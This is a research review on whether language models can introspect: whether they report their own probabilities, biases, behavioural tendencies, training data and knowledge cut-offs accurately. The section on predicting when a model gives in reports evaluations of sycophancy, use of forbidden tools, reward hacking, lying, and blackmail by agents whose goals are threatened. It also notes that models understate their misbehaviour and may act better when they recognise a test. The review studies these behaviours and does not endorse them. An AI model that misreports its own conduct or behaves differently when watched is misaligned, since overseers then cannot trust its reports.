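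Questions about grammar might be a poor test, since a good answer can rightly differ from the model's probabilities. The second experiment therefore asked about word prediction. It used four sets of 1,000 sentence beginnings, each with two possible last words that are about equally common in English. In one example, the word after Van Gogh's proposing could be "marriage" or "fielder". One set came from Wikipedia and another from news published after most of the models were trained. The third was nonsense with roughly normal sentence structure, and the fourth was random words. The last two sets have no right answers, so a model's answers and probabilities can't match just because both are right. A model's answers still matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict.

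The comparison among the OLMo models is the most convincing. Across all the sets of sentences, being the same model changed the correlation by between −0.011 and 0.008, while the correlations themselves averaged between 0.14 and 0.40. If these models had any privileged access to their word probabilities, it was too small to matter. Song and colleagues note that larger commercial models might do better and that training might help.

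### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did train their models, and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked models about their own behaviour in imagined situations. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of the model's reply would be if it were asked to continue the sentence. Other questions asked whether the reply would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

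The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 correct answers to such questions about itself, and GPT-4o on the same number of correct answers about Llama. On new questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, did so 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, up from 32.6 per cent before training, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after the first 10,000 examples.

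One result from Binder and colleagues comes close to showing that a model can report its own probabilities. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, the second letter of its reply will be "a" 70 per cent of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question and no percentages. Yet when the researchers repeatedly sampled Llama's predictions on a task of this kind, the distribution of those predictions was close to that of its actual replies. The average error was 8.7, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour.

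The model's predictions also changed when its behaviour did. The researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about itself in the training data. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. If the model had been relying on a stored description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions would have kept matching the old replies.

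The advantage disappeared on other tasks. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point even on the easier tasks. The training also didn't consistently improve the models' scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

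Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji", its usual next word, and then report "u". This would explain the failures with long replies, which a model can't work out in one step. It would also explain why GPT-4o is bad at predicting Llama, if it arrives at its own next word instead of Llama's.

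On this account, the two studies may not conflict. A near-twin of Llama would usually arrive at "Fuji" too, and could predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself. Binder and colleagues didn't test near-twins, which is Song and colleagues' main objection. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found signs of both effects. Models trained to explain their own internal workings did so better than other models could, even more capable ones, but models also explained another model better the more similar it was to them.

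Later results are divided. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave newer models four tasks without training them, including predicting a particular word of their own reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison didn't control for similarity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do.

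By contrast, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and had them predict what they would do next. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for the predictions of an outside model that read the same record.

Training can also make models better at predicting their own behaviour, but this doesn't settle whether they have better access to their own workings than an outsider does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies because two variables were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. They trained models on many such experiments to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their behaviour, and the models improved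 even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But the researchers avoid calling this introspection, since a model could learn which changes matter without using information about its internal state.

### What counts as introspection

Part of the dispute is over what "introspection" means. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped cause the report.

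Comșa and Shanahan examine two possible cases of introspection in Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They dismiss this description as an imitation of how people talk about writing. In the second, a model had to judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. It couldn't look up the setting, but a high temperature makes text more erratic, and the model could notice this in its own reply. They accept a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection.

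*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues that this standard is too loose. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires an advantage over outsiders, a stricter standard that the stated decision weights probably failed. People's knowledge of their own hunger meets a similar requirement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of something people know about themselves without having to observe their own behaviour.

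The objection also has experimental support. The researchers told four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge their own temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low temperature after a factual one. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

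The temperature reports usually failed even the looser standard, because they followed the style of the sentence instead of the temperature setting. This is a different fault from a lack of privileged access, since an outsider who measured the setting would at least have got the right answer.

### Two test designs re-examined

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues argue that strong introspection requires both privileged access and some internal representation of the model's own state, beyond the ordinary processing that produces its answers. They then re-examine two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection.

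In the first kind of experiment, researchers measure something in a model's activations as it reads a sentence and turn the measurement into a label. They show the model several labelled sentences and have it label new ones. The model might succeed without access to its activations, even though the labels come from them. For example, one study used descriptions of right and wrong actions and took its labels from a classifier trained to separate the two, so a model could get the labels right just by judging the actions.

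To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before they trained the classifier. The classifier still measured a definite property of the activations, but one unrelated to ethics. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the test, a simple classifier given only the representations of the words before any processing did as well as the model.

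A second study gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had them predict how strongly their activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B chose the correct one of three classes in 46 per cent of cases for the true answer and 54 per cent for the false one. A simple classifier given only the unprocessed representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 50 and 55 per cent. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on properties such as how common each name is. If so, simple properties such as word frequency can make a model appear to know its own beliefs.

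The other kind of experiment inserts a concept into a model's activations and tests whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. However, Singh and colleagues found that two open models also reported an inserted thought when the prompt had merely told them to be obsessed with something. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple classifier can locate such a change almost perfectly, so reporting it may not require broad access to the model's workings. These experiments test awareness of a temporary state, and a model could pass them without being able to say anything about its training data.

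### Why a report on training data need not be privileged

The stricter definition sets the wrong standard for reports on training data. Anyone who has the corpus can count its words, and no model will be more accurate than that count. Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts that can't be derived from the training data, so a correct statement about the data could never qualify as introspection. But an auditor without the corpus wants to know what it contains, and a correct answer is useful even if many other models could have given it.

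The looser definition is closer to what the auditor needs, because it requires an answer that would change if the counts changed. The temperature experiment shows how easily a model can fail to meet this requirement. The models based their answers on how crazy a sentence sounded, and a model judging how often a name occurs may similarly rely on how famous the name is.

The results from the OLMo near-twins also look less discouraging if the aim is to learn about training data. Those models were trained on the same data, so if a model was accurately reporting what it had learned from that data, its answers should have matched its twin's probabilities about as well as its own, and they did. But the answers about grammar matched the probabilities of unrelated models almost as well. This is a problem for auditors, because those answers may have reflected what all large collections of English have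 in common instead of anything particular to one corpus.

Song and colleagues didn't choose their sentences to bring out differences between corpora, so their experiments can't settle this. A better test would find pairs of words in which the first is more common than the second in one open corpus but less common in another, then ask models trained on each corpus which word appeared more often in their training data. If each model's answers matched its own corpus, they would be real reports on that data, even if a nearly identical model gave the same answers.

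For an open model, reading the probabilities may still be better than asking. The probabilities aren't counts of the training data either, and post-training changes them, but reading them avoids the additional errors a model makes when it has to put the information into an answer. Outsiders often can't read the probabilities of commercial models. Hu and Levy note that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any word they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

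## Describing one's own biases and habits

Models in ordinary use have many habits that no experimenter deliberately trained into them. For example, a model may give in when a user insists on a wrong answer, or associate certain jobs with men. Researchers can rarely trace these habits to particular training texts, so they check a model's description of its habits against its behaviour.

### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

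Psychologists distinguish the attitudes people state from the associations that appear in indirect tests. Many people who say they treat everyone alike still sort words faster when the pairings fit a stereotype. The best-known indirect test, the Implicit Association Test, measures this difference in speed. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted it for eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025).

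GPT-4 showed almost no bias when questioned directly. One question on a standard test is which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the text didn't contain the answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

The word-association test gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them about weddings and half about offices. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The bias score is:

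share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means the pairings are balanced, and −1 means they are all reversed. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it had to choose between "black" and "white", it paired "black" with all eight negative words and "white" with all eight positive ones.

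Across 33,600 prompts, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The larger models tended to be more biased.

In a second test, the models made decisions. For example, a model would describe a married couple called Julia and Ben, then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. The published test statistic implies that about 61 per cent of decisions went against the marginalised group, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased model. GPT-4 was less biased when asked about one person at a time. It said that a female student should study science in 91 per cent of its answers, and that she should study humanities in 100 per cent.

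When GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Part of this link may come from the model staying consistent with its earlier answers, since a pairing of "management" with Ben is still in the context when it assigns the workshops.

The direct questions didn't ask GPT-4 to describe its associations, though these results are often described as a gap between what models say and what they do. "Not enough info" is the right answer about the two unemployed people, whatever the model associates with them. Bai and colleagues came closest to asking for a self-report when they had GPT-4 moderate its own answers, and it largely failed to notice the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked whether it could be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in the pairings it had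 just made. The pairings were already in the conversation, so any other reader could have noticed the bias too.

### Newer models, with and without reasoning

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gave the word-association test to newer models. It used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, so the average bias scores in the table are probably higher than they would be for a fresh selection.

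| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning in writing before answering greatly reduced the bias for Claude but hardly changed it for Gemini and Llama. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

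Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people mostly write about causing damage or illness, while they write about restoring peace or health. When asked to rate such words, the models gave the two kinds similar ratings, but in the association test they tended to pair words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning didn't reduce this tendency, so it seems to make some models apply what they have learned about treating social groups fairly without changing their other word associations.

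A model's choices follow this regularity of text, but its ratings don't seem to reflect it. There were only four words of each kind, though, so the ratings could have revealed only a large difference. The small differences in the ratings also had the same sign in all four models, so the ratings may reflect the words that usually appear near the rated words.

The gap between direct questions and word associations also appears for other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in seven models' direct answers, but in most cases the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, criticise earlier tests for mixing up a model's refusals with its performance on the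 task. The problem matters more for the decisions in the study by Bai and colleagues, where models refused about 20 per cent of the time, than for the word associations, where they never refused.

The associations probably come from training text, since simple programs that represent each word only by the words that appear near it in a corpus show similar ones. But Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may have strengthened them, because it often relies on people comparing two answers.

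### Predicting when a model will give in

*Strangers to Themselves* tests self-description directly, by asking models how often they would do something and measuring how often they do it. It covers 12 entries from six labs: six small or medium-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations measure:

- discrimination in decisions such as loans
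- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on exam questions
- sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user who is wrong
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- harmful acts such as blackmail by an AI agent whose goals are under threat.

In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model changes. The researchers also describe the situation to the model and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between stated and measured rates across 23 subjects, so a model scores well if it states higher rates for the subjects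 in which it changes its answer more often. Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 for every subject. The correlation is undefined when every answer is the same, so the researchers counted it as zero.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, because they contain chance errors. In an invented example, a model gives in 30 per cent of the time on average, and its true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 across subjects, which is a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. Measuring each rate on 20 questions adds an error with a variance of about 0.3 × 0.7/20 = 0.0105. The true differences make up 0.0225/0.033, or 68 per cent, of the total variance. This share is called the reliability. Its square root, 0.83, is the highest correlation one can expect, which the researchers call the noise ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below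 one half, which left 93 of 108.

They tried fifteen ways of predicting the rates, giving the model only a description of the situation in some and the exact test questions in others. In the most important control, they asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If a model has information specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do.

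### A theory of AI assistants

They didn't. The table gives average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Who answers, and about whom | Given a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The tested model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The average of the other models' measured behaviour did better than any of these, at 0.53. Observing other models would therefore be a better way to learn in which situations a model will misbehave than asking the model itself.

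With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within chance error. The 0.35 figure also needs care, because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels some of their individual mistakes. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers. These correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

The researchers also removed "you" from the description of the situation as well as from the question, in case the word had led models to simulate themselves even when answering about AI agents in general. Models again did equally well when answering about themselves and about AI agents.

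This fits the earlier finding that an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both read the same record of that behaviour. The researchers suggest that models have learned what AI assistants are generally like from text about them, and describe that when asked about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar explanation for people's accounts of their own behaviour. The researchers' explanation fits their results, but they didn't trace any answer to such text.

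Models' ratings of their inner states have a similar weakness. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were during conversations, and compared each rating with probes, which are simple measurements of such states in a model's activations. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than it followed any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give eight. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, almost as closely as with their ratings of "the assistant".

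### Answers that flatter

*Strangers to Themselves* did find one consistent difference between what models said about themselves and what they said about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description stated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they stated rates 7 points higher for themselves. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they had planned in advance.

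Models also tended to understate their harmful behaviour. On the evaluation with forbidden tools, their stated rates were 42 points too low on average. But the less flattering answer isn't always more accurate. When models were asked how often they or AI agents would choose a wrong answer to earn a higher score, their answers about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points too high.

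The reason may be that models treat "would you" as a question about what they ought to do. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49 per cent of answers about AI agents. Models denied the behaviour more strongly when the question described it more explicitly. One Gemini model estimated that it would choose high-scoring wrong answers 75 per cent of the time, but its estimate fell to 0 when the question made clear that the answers were wrong.

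### Larger models and further training

Larger models weren't clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, the self-reports of the three leading models scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Reasoning improved the self-reports of two of the three leading models when they saw the exact questions, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

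The researchers fine-tuned four models on records of their own tendency to say yes, which helped the models report that tendency. They measured it as how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". On question types left out of the training, the correlation between stated and actual tendencies rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

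Training also changed the habit, so a model may learn to describe how it used to behave. The published figures show this only for Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. For Llama, the researchers' main example of the problem, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.93, so its predictions fitted its new behaviour better.

Before any training, two of the four models, Gemma and Qwen, already predicted this tendency well, with correlations of 0.76. That is hard to reconcile with the main result. The researchers report that the tendency barely correlates between models, so a general picture of AI assistants shouldn't help much with these predictions. Asking the same models about AI agents in general would show whether their predictions reflect self-knowledge.

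The training didn't broadly improve results elsewhere. When the researchers instead trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, as Binder and colleagues had done, its accuracy on that task rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the average correlation of its self-reports in the behavioural evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### How much there was to know

A model can't show special knowledge of itself if all models behave alike. To estimate how much of a behaviour is particular to one model, the researchers calculated 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between that model's measured rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. For choosing high-scoring wrong answers, r was about 0.89, and a ceiling of 0.94 would give 1 − (0.89/0.94)² ≈ 0.10. Only about 10 per cent of the reliable variation would then be particular to the model. For exam questions the figure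 was about 4 per cent, so failing to find self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that models lack it.

The figure was about 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules, but this evaluation is a poor test for other reasons. It had only seven test conditions per model, and the models saw only the opening situation. Even someone who knows their own character would find it difficult to predict how a long conversation with an insistent customer will end. The same difficulty applies to the other agentic evaluations, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools.

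The discrimination test avoids most of these problems. About 76 per cent of the reliable variation was particular to each model, the models saw the full questions, and each correlation uses 33 comparisons. The models' answers about themselves scored 0.26, the same as their answers about AI agents. This match is probably the study's best evidence that the models lacked special self-knowledge, although five of the 12 entries were left out because their measured rates were too noisy. The models' answers about themselves still contained a little information that other models' behaviour didn't, which could be self-knowledge or could come from reading the questions carefully.

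The scoring also can't credit a model for correctly reporting that it never misbehaves. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of the tested scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts, so "never" would have been the right answer. But the researchers had to drop these cases because there was no variation to predict. The models may also have recognised some scenarios as tests and behaved better than they otherwise would.

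### Why planted habits are easier to describe

Models did much better when researchers had trained the habits into them. Plunkett and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could state random decision weights it had learned only from choices. Because the weights were random, GPT-4o couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about AI assistants. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a Gemma model trained to take risks described itself correctly in every answer.

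Differences in the questions explain some of the contrast. Bozoukov and colleagues asked for a single word, such as "risk" or "safety", while *Strangers to Themselves* asked models to tell apart dozens of situations in which the same habit is stronger or weaker. A model could know that it often gives in to users and still score zero if it didn't know on which subjects it does so most. The questions can't explain all of the contrast, because the models were often wrong about the overall rate too, and the questions about decision weights also required detailed answers.

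A planted habit is usually narrow and strong. Thousands of examples push the model in one direction within a short period, and for simple habits the result can be close to a single steering vector, which affects both choices and self-descriptions. An ordinary habit such as sycophancy may instead come from many small influences that are not combined anywhere in the model. *Strangers to Themselves* proposes a similar explanation, that a feature of the next reply exists in the model's activations as it answers, but how often that feature appears across many situations may not be represented anywhere. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by trying to read these rates from a model's activations.

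Researchers have tested only parts of this explanation. The steering-vector experiments included no ordinary habit for comparison. Atkinson and colleagues found that a model's reports of its decision weights needed much more training to become accurate than its choices did, so the amount of training matters. Nobody appears to have trained the same habit into a model at several strengths, or scattered it through a large and varied corpus, and then measured how well the model describes it.

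Even strong planted habits can be hard for a model to describe without help. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, planted seven hidden behaviours, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. They trained a separate add-on for each model on the data that had produced its behaviour, and these add-ons detected all seven. Shenoy and colleagues' general-purpose adapter missed some of the behaviours completely and consistently reported wrong ones instead.

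There is some direct evidence that the accuracy of a model's self-reports also depends on how well the question matches the training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training on rates or on single replies improved only predictions of the same kind. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, using either example recipes or rewards. When asked what it would cook with, the model avoided all five in about 90 per cent of dishes, up from 4 per cent. But when asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five after training on examples and 0.07 after training with rewards, down from 0.48 before training.

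The training seems to have suppressed the names themselves. Before this training, the model mentioned at least one of the five in 93 per cent of its answers about what a professional chef would use. That share fell to 36 per cent after training on examples and 14 per cent after training with rewards. To report the habit, the model had to write the words it had learned to avoid, which isn't true of most habits. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data didn't help.

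Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the habit, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the figure probably comes from a model without the habit. A model with the habit would avoid all five ingredients, including garlic, in 90 per cent of dishes, but the model that wrote these recipes left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time.

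Post-training may also teach models to describe themselves as honest and harmless. This would explain the flattering answers and the constant zeros in *Strangers to Themselves*, where every model asked about using forbidden tools said it would not do so in any of the situations. The random weights of an imaginary flat buyer don't conflict with that self-description.

The researchers tested whether models were concealing better knowledge when they made such denials. They used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which people say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives its rate without anyone having to admit to it directly. Across six models and four evaluations, the resulting rates had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour. Rewriting the question in slang led one model to give informative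 answers about forbidden tools instead of denials, but this didn't work for the other models.

Learned denial therefore seems to explain why the stated rates are so low, but not why models lack knowledge of when they misbehave. The researchers tested only post-trained models. Asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions would show more directly what post-training changes, although a base model may continue the text instead of answering.

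## What an overseer can learn by asking

An auditor is likely to start with simpler questions than how often a model gives in to users, such as whether a certain text was in the training data, what date the data run to, and what they consist of. All three questions have definite answers, but for most commercial models only the developer knows them.

### Stock answers

*Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets!* (Haresamudram and Shanbhogue, 2024) includes GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer when asked whether it had trained on HHAR, a public set of readings from wearable sensors. The model replied that it had no access to its training data and that OpenAI had not disclosed the specific datasets, so "I cannot confirm whether the HHAR wearables dataset was included".

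This is true, since a model can't look anything up in its corpus. But the same reply would fit any dataset, so an auditor learns nothing about HHAR from it. GPT-3.5 also described its data as a mixture of licensed, human-written and public material, which is about as specific as developers' own descriptions. For example, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) note in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* that Google's account of Gemini's data mentions "web documents, books, and code". Nobody appears to have checked a model's account of its data mixture against an open corpus.

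Asking a model to continue a text can reveal more than asking it about the text. Haresamudram and Shanbhogue gave GPT-4 ten consecutive rows from each of five public sensor datasets and had it write the next row. GPT-4 reproduced blocks of readings from one of them, Daphnet, fairly accurately. Exact matches over many digits are hard to explain unless the model had seen the file, though near misses are weak evidence because consecutive readings are often similar.

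### Up to what date?

Models usually answer questions about their cut-off date with a month and a year. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared these answers with the developers' dates for 35 models. They also measured where each model's knowledge ended by asking 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and using an algorithm to find dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. The table shows six of the models.

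| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
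| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers gave a date for 23 of the 35 models. Six of these models named the same month as their developer, and the other 17 named an earlier one. At least nine were more than a year too early.

If the models were roughly estimating their cut-off dates from their data, some of their answers should have been too late. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, which is the cut-off date of GPT-3.5, the model that powered the early ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave that date as one of its two answers. Many web pages quote ChatGPT stating its cut-off, so these models may have learned to repeat that date.

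Even a correct date may come from post-training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding which year a model treats as the current one. One was to ask the model, and the other was to give it a phrase such as "In 2019 there", vary the year, and look up the probabilities of the next verb. The second method's estimate is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were".

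Across 13 base models, the year estimated from the verbs was on average only about 10 months from the end of the pretraining data. The estimate also changed with the data. For OLMo-2, which is pretrained in two stages, it rose by two years after the second stage. The year implied by counts of years and verb tenses in the corpus also rose, by four or six years depending on the counting method.

Before post-training, the OLMo-2 models gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After the first stage of post-training, both sizes of the model consistently answered 2023, which was also the most common year in the post-training examples. When a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) named a different year, the models gave that year 94.6 per cent of the time, but their verbs matched it only 1.7 per cent of the time. The verbs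 are therefore better evidence about the pretraining data than the stated year, but an overseer needs access to the model's probabilities to use them.

### The end of the data and the end of knowledge

A correct cut-off date can still mislead, because a model may know little about the last months or years before it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. The paper defines a model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia as the month whose versions the model predicts best. Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had an effective cut-off in that same month. The RedPajama models had an effective cut-off in 2019, although their data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

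Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the open corpora. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. A model's training data may therefore include many old versions of a page and only one new version.

Van Adrichem and colleagues calculate that this method misses the cut-off by 2.71 years on average. Part of that error arises because they compared its estimates with the end of the training data, while Cheng and colleagues designed it to find which version of a source the model knows best.

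A model's knowledge can also end at different times for different subjects. Llama 3.3 70B's answers about news got worse in February 2023 and again in September. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on economic and financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although its answers still indicated knowledge of such facts for another seven quarters.

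Qian and colleagues asked whether researchers can test a model's forecasting skill on past events, which works only if the model doesn't already know what happened. They collected 2,226 dated facts, such as Intel's share price at the end of January 2021. The model had to choose the right value from three or four options. In a separate prompt, they asked it whether it knew the value or was guessing. To measure knowledge, they left out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. A model that guessed would then be right about 27 per cent of the time.

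GPT-5 was right 76 per cent of the time but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the facts. The 38 per cent figure includes easier facts that the 76 per cent figure leaves out. Other figures in the paper imply that, with those facts excluded, it claimed to know about 45 per cent. It was right on about 95 per cent of the facts it claimed to know and about 61 per cent of those it said it didn't know.

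GPT-5 may have been honest in these cases, since it could have picked the right price from four options on a hunch. But a hunch that comes from the training data undermines a forecasting test as much as a clear memory does. The instructions also affected what GPT-5 claimed to know much more than how accurately it answered. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if it were the month before the event, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent.

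The release date is a safer limit, because a model can't have trained on text written after its release. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a developer can add newer information through the system prompt.

### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference uses statistical tests to try to detect whether a text was in the training data, without relying on the model's answer. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text. Pretraining makes the model better at predicting its training text, so unusually good predictions suggest that the model has seen the text.

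Researchers usually score a test of whether a text was in the training data by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the test rates a random text from the data as more likely to have been in it than a random text that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Morris and colleagues trained models on datasets of different sizes and found that membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data, fails for the average text once the dataset is large enough relative to the model.

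Nik Khah checked the test against exact counts. He took sentences from the middle of six famous novels and looked up how often each occurred in OLMo-2's pretraining corpus. For comparison, he mostly used sentences with one word changed, such as "house" to "cottage", after checking that the new version didn't occur in the corpus.

| Sentences | Copies in the corpus | AUC for OLMo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|
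| From the middle of novels | 1–9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of novels | 10–99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of novels | 100–999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | median 1,192 | 0.83 |

The test did only slightly better than chance on the ordinary sentences, and having more copies didn't help. It did much better on the famous lines, but there were only 12 of them, and the effect of their high counts can't be separated from the effect of their fame.

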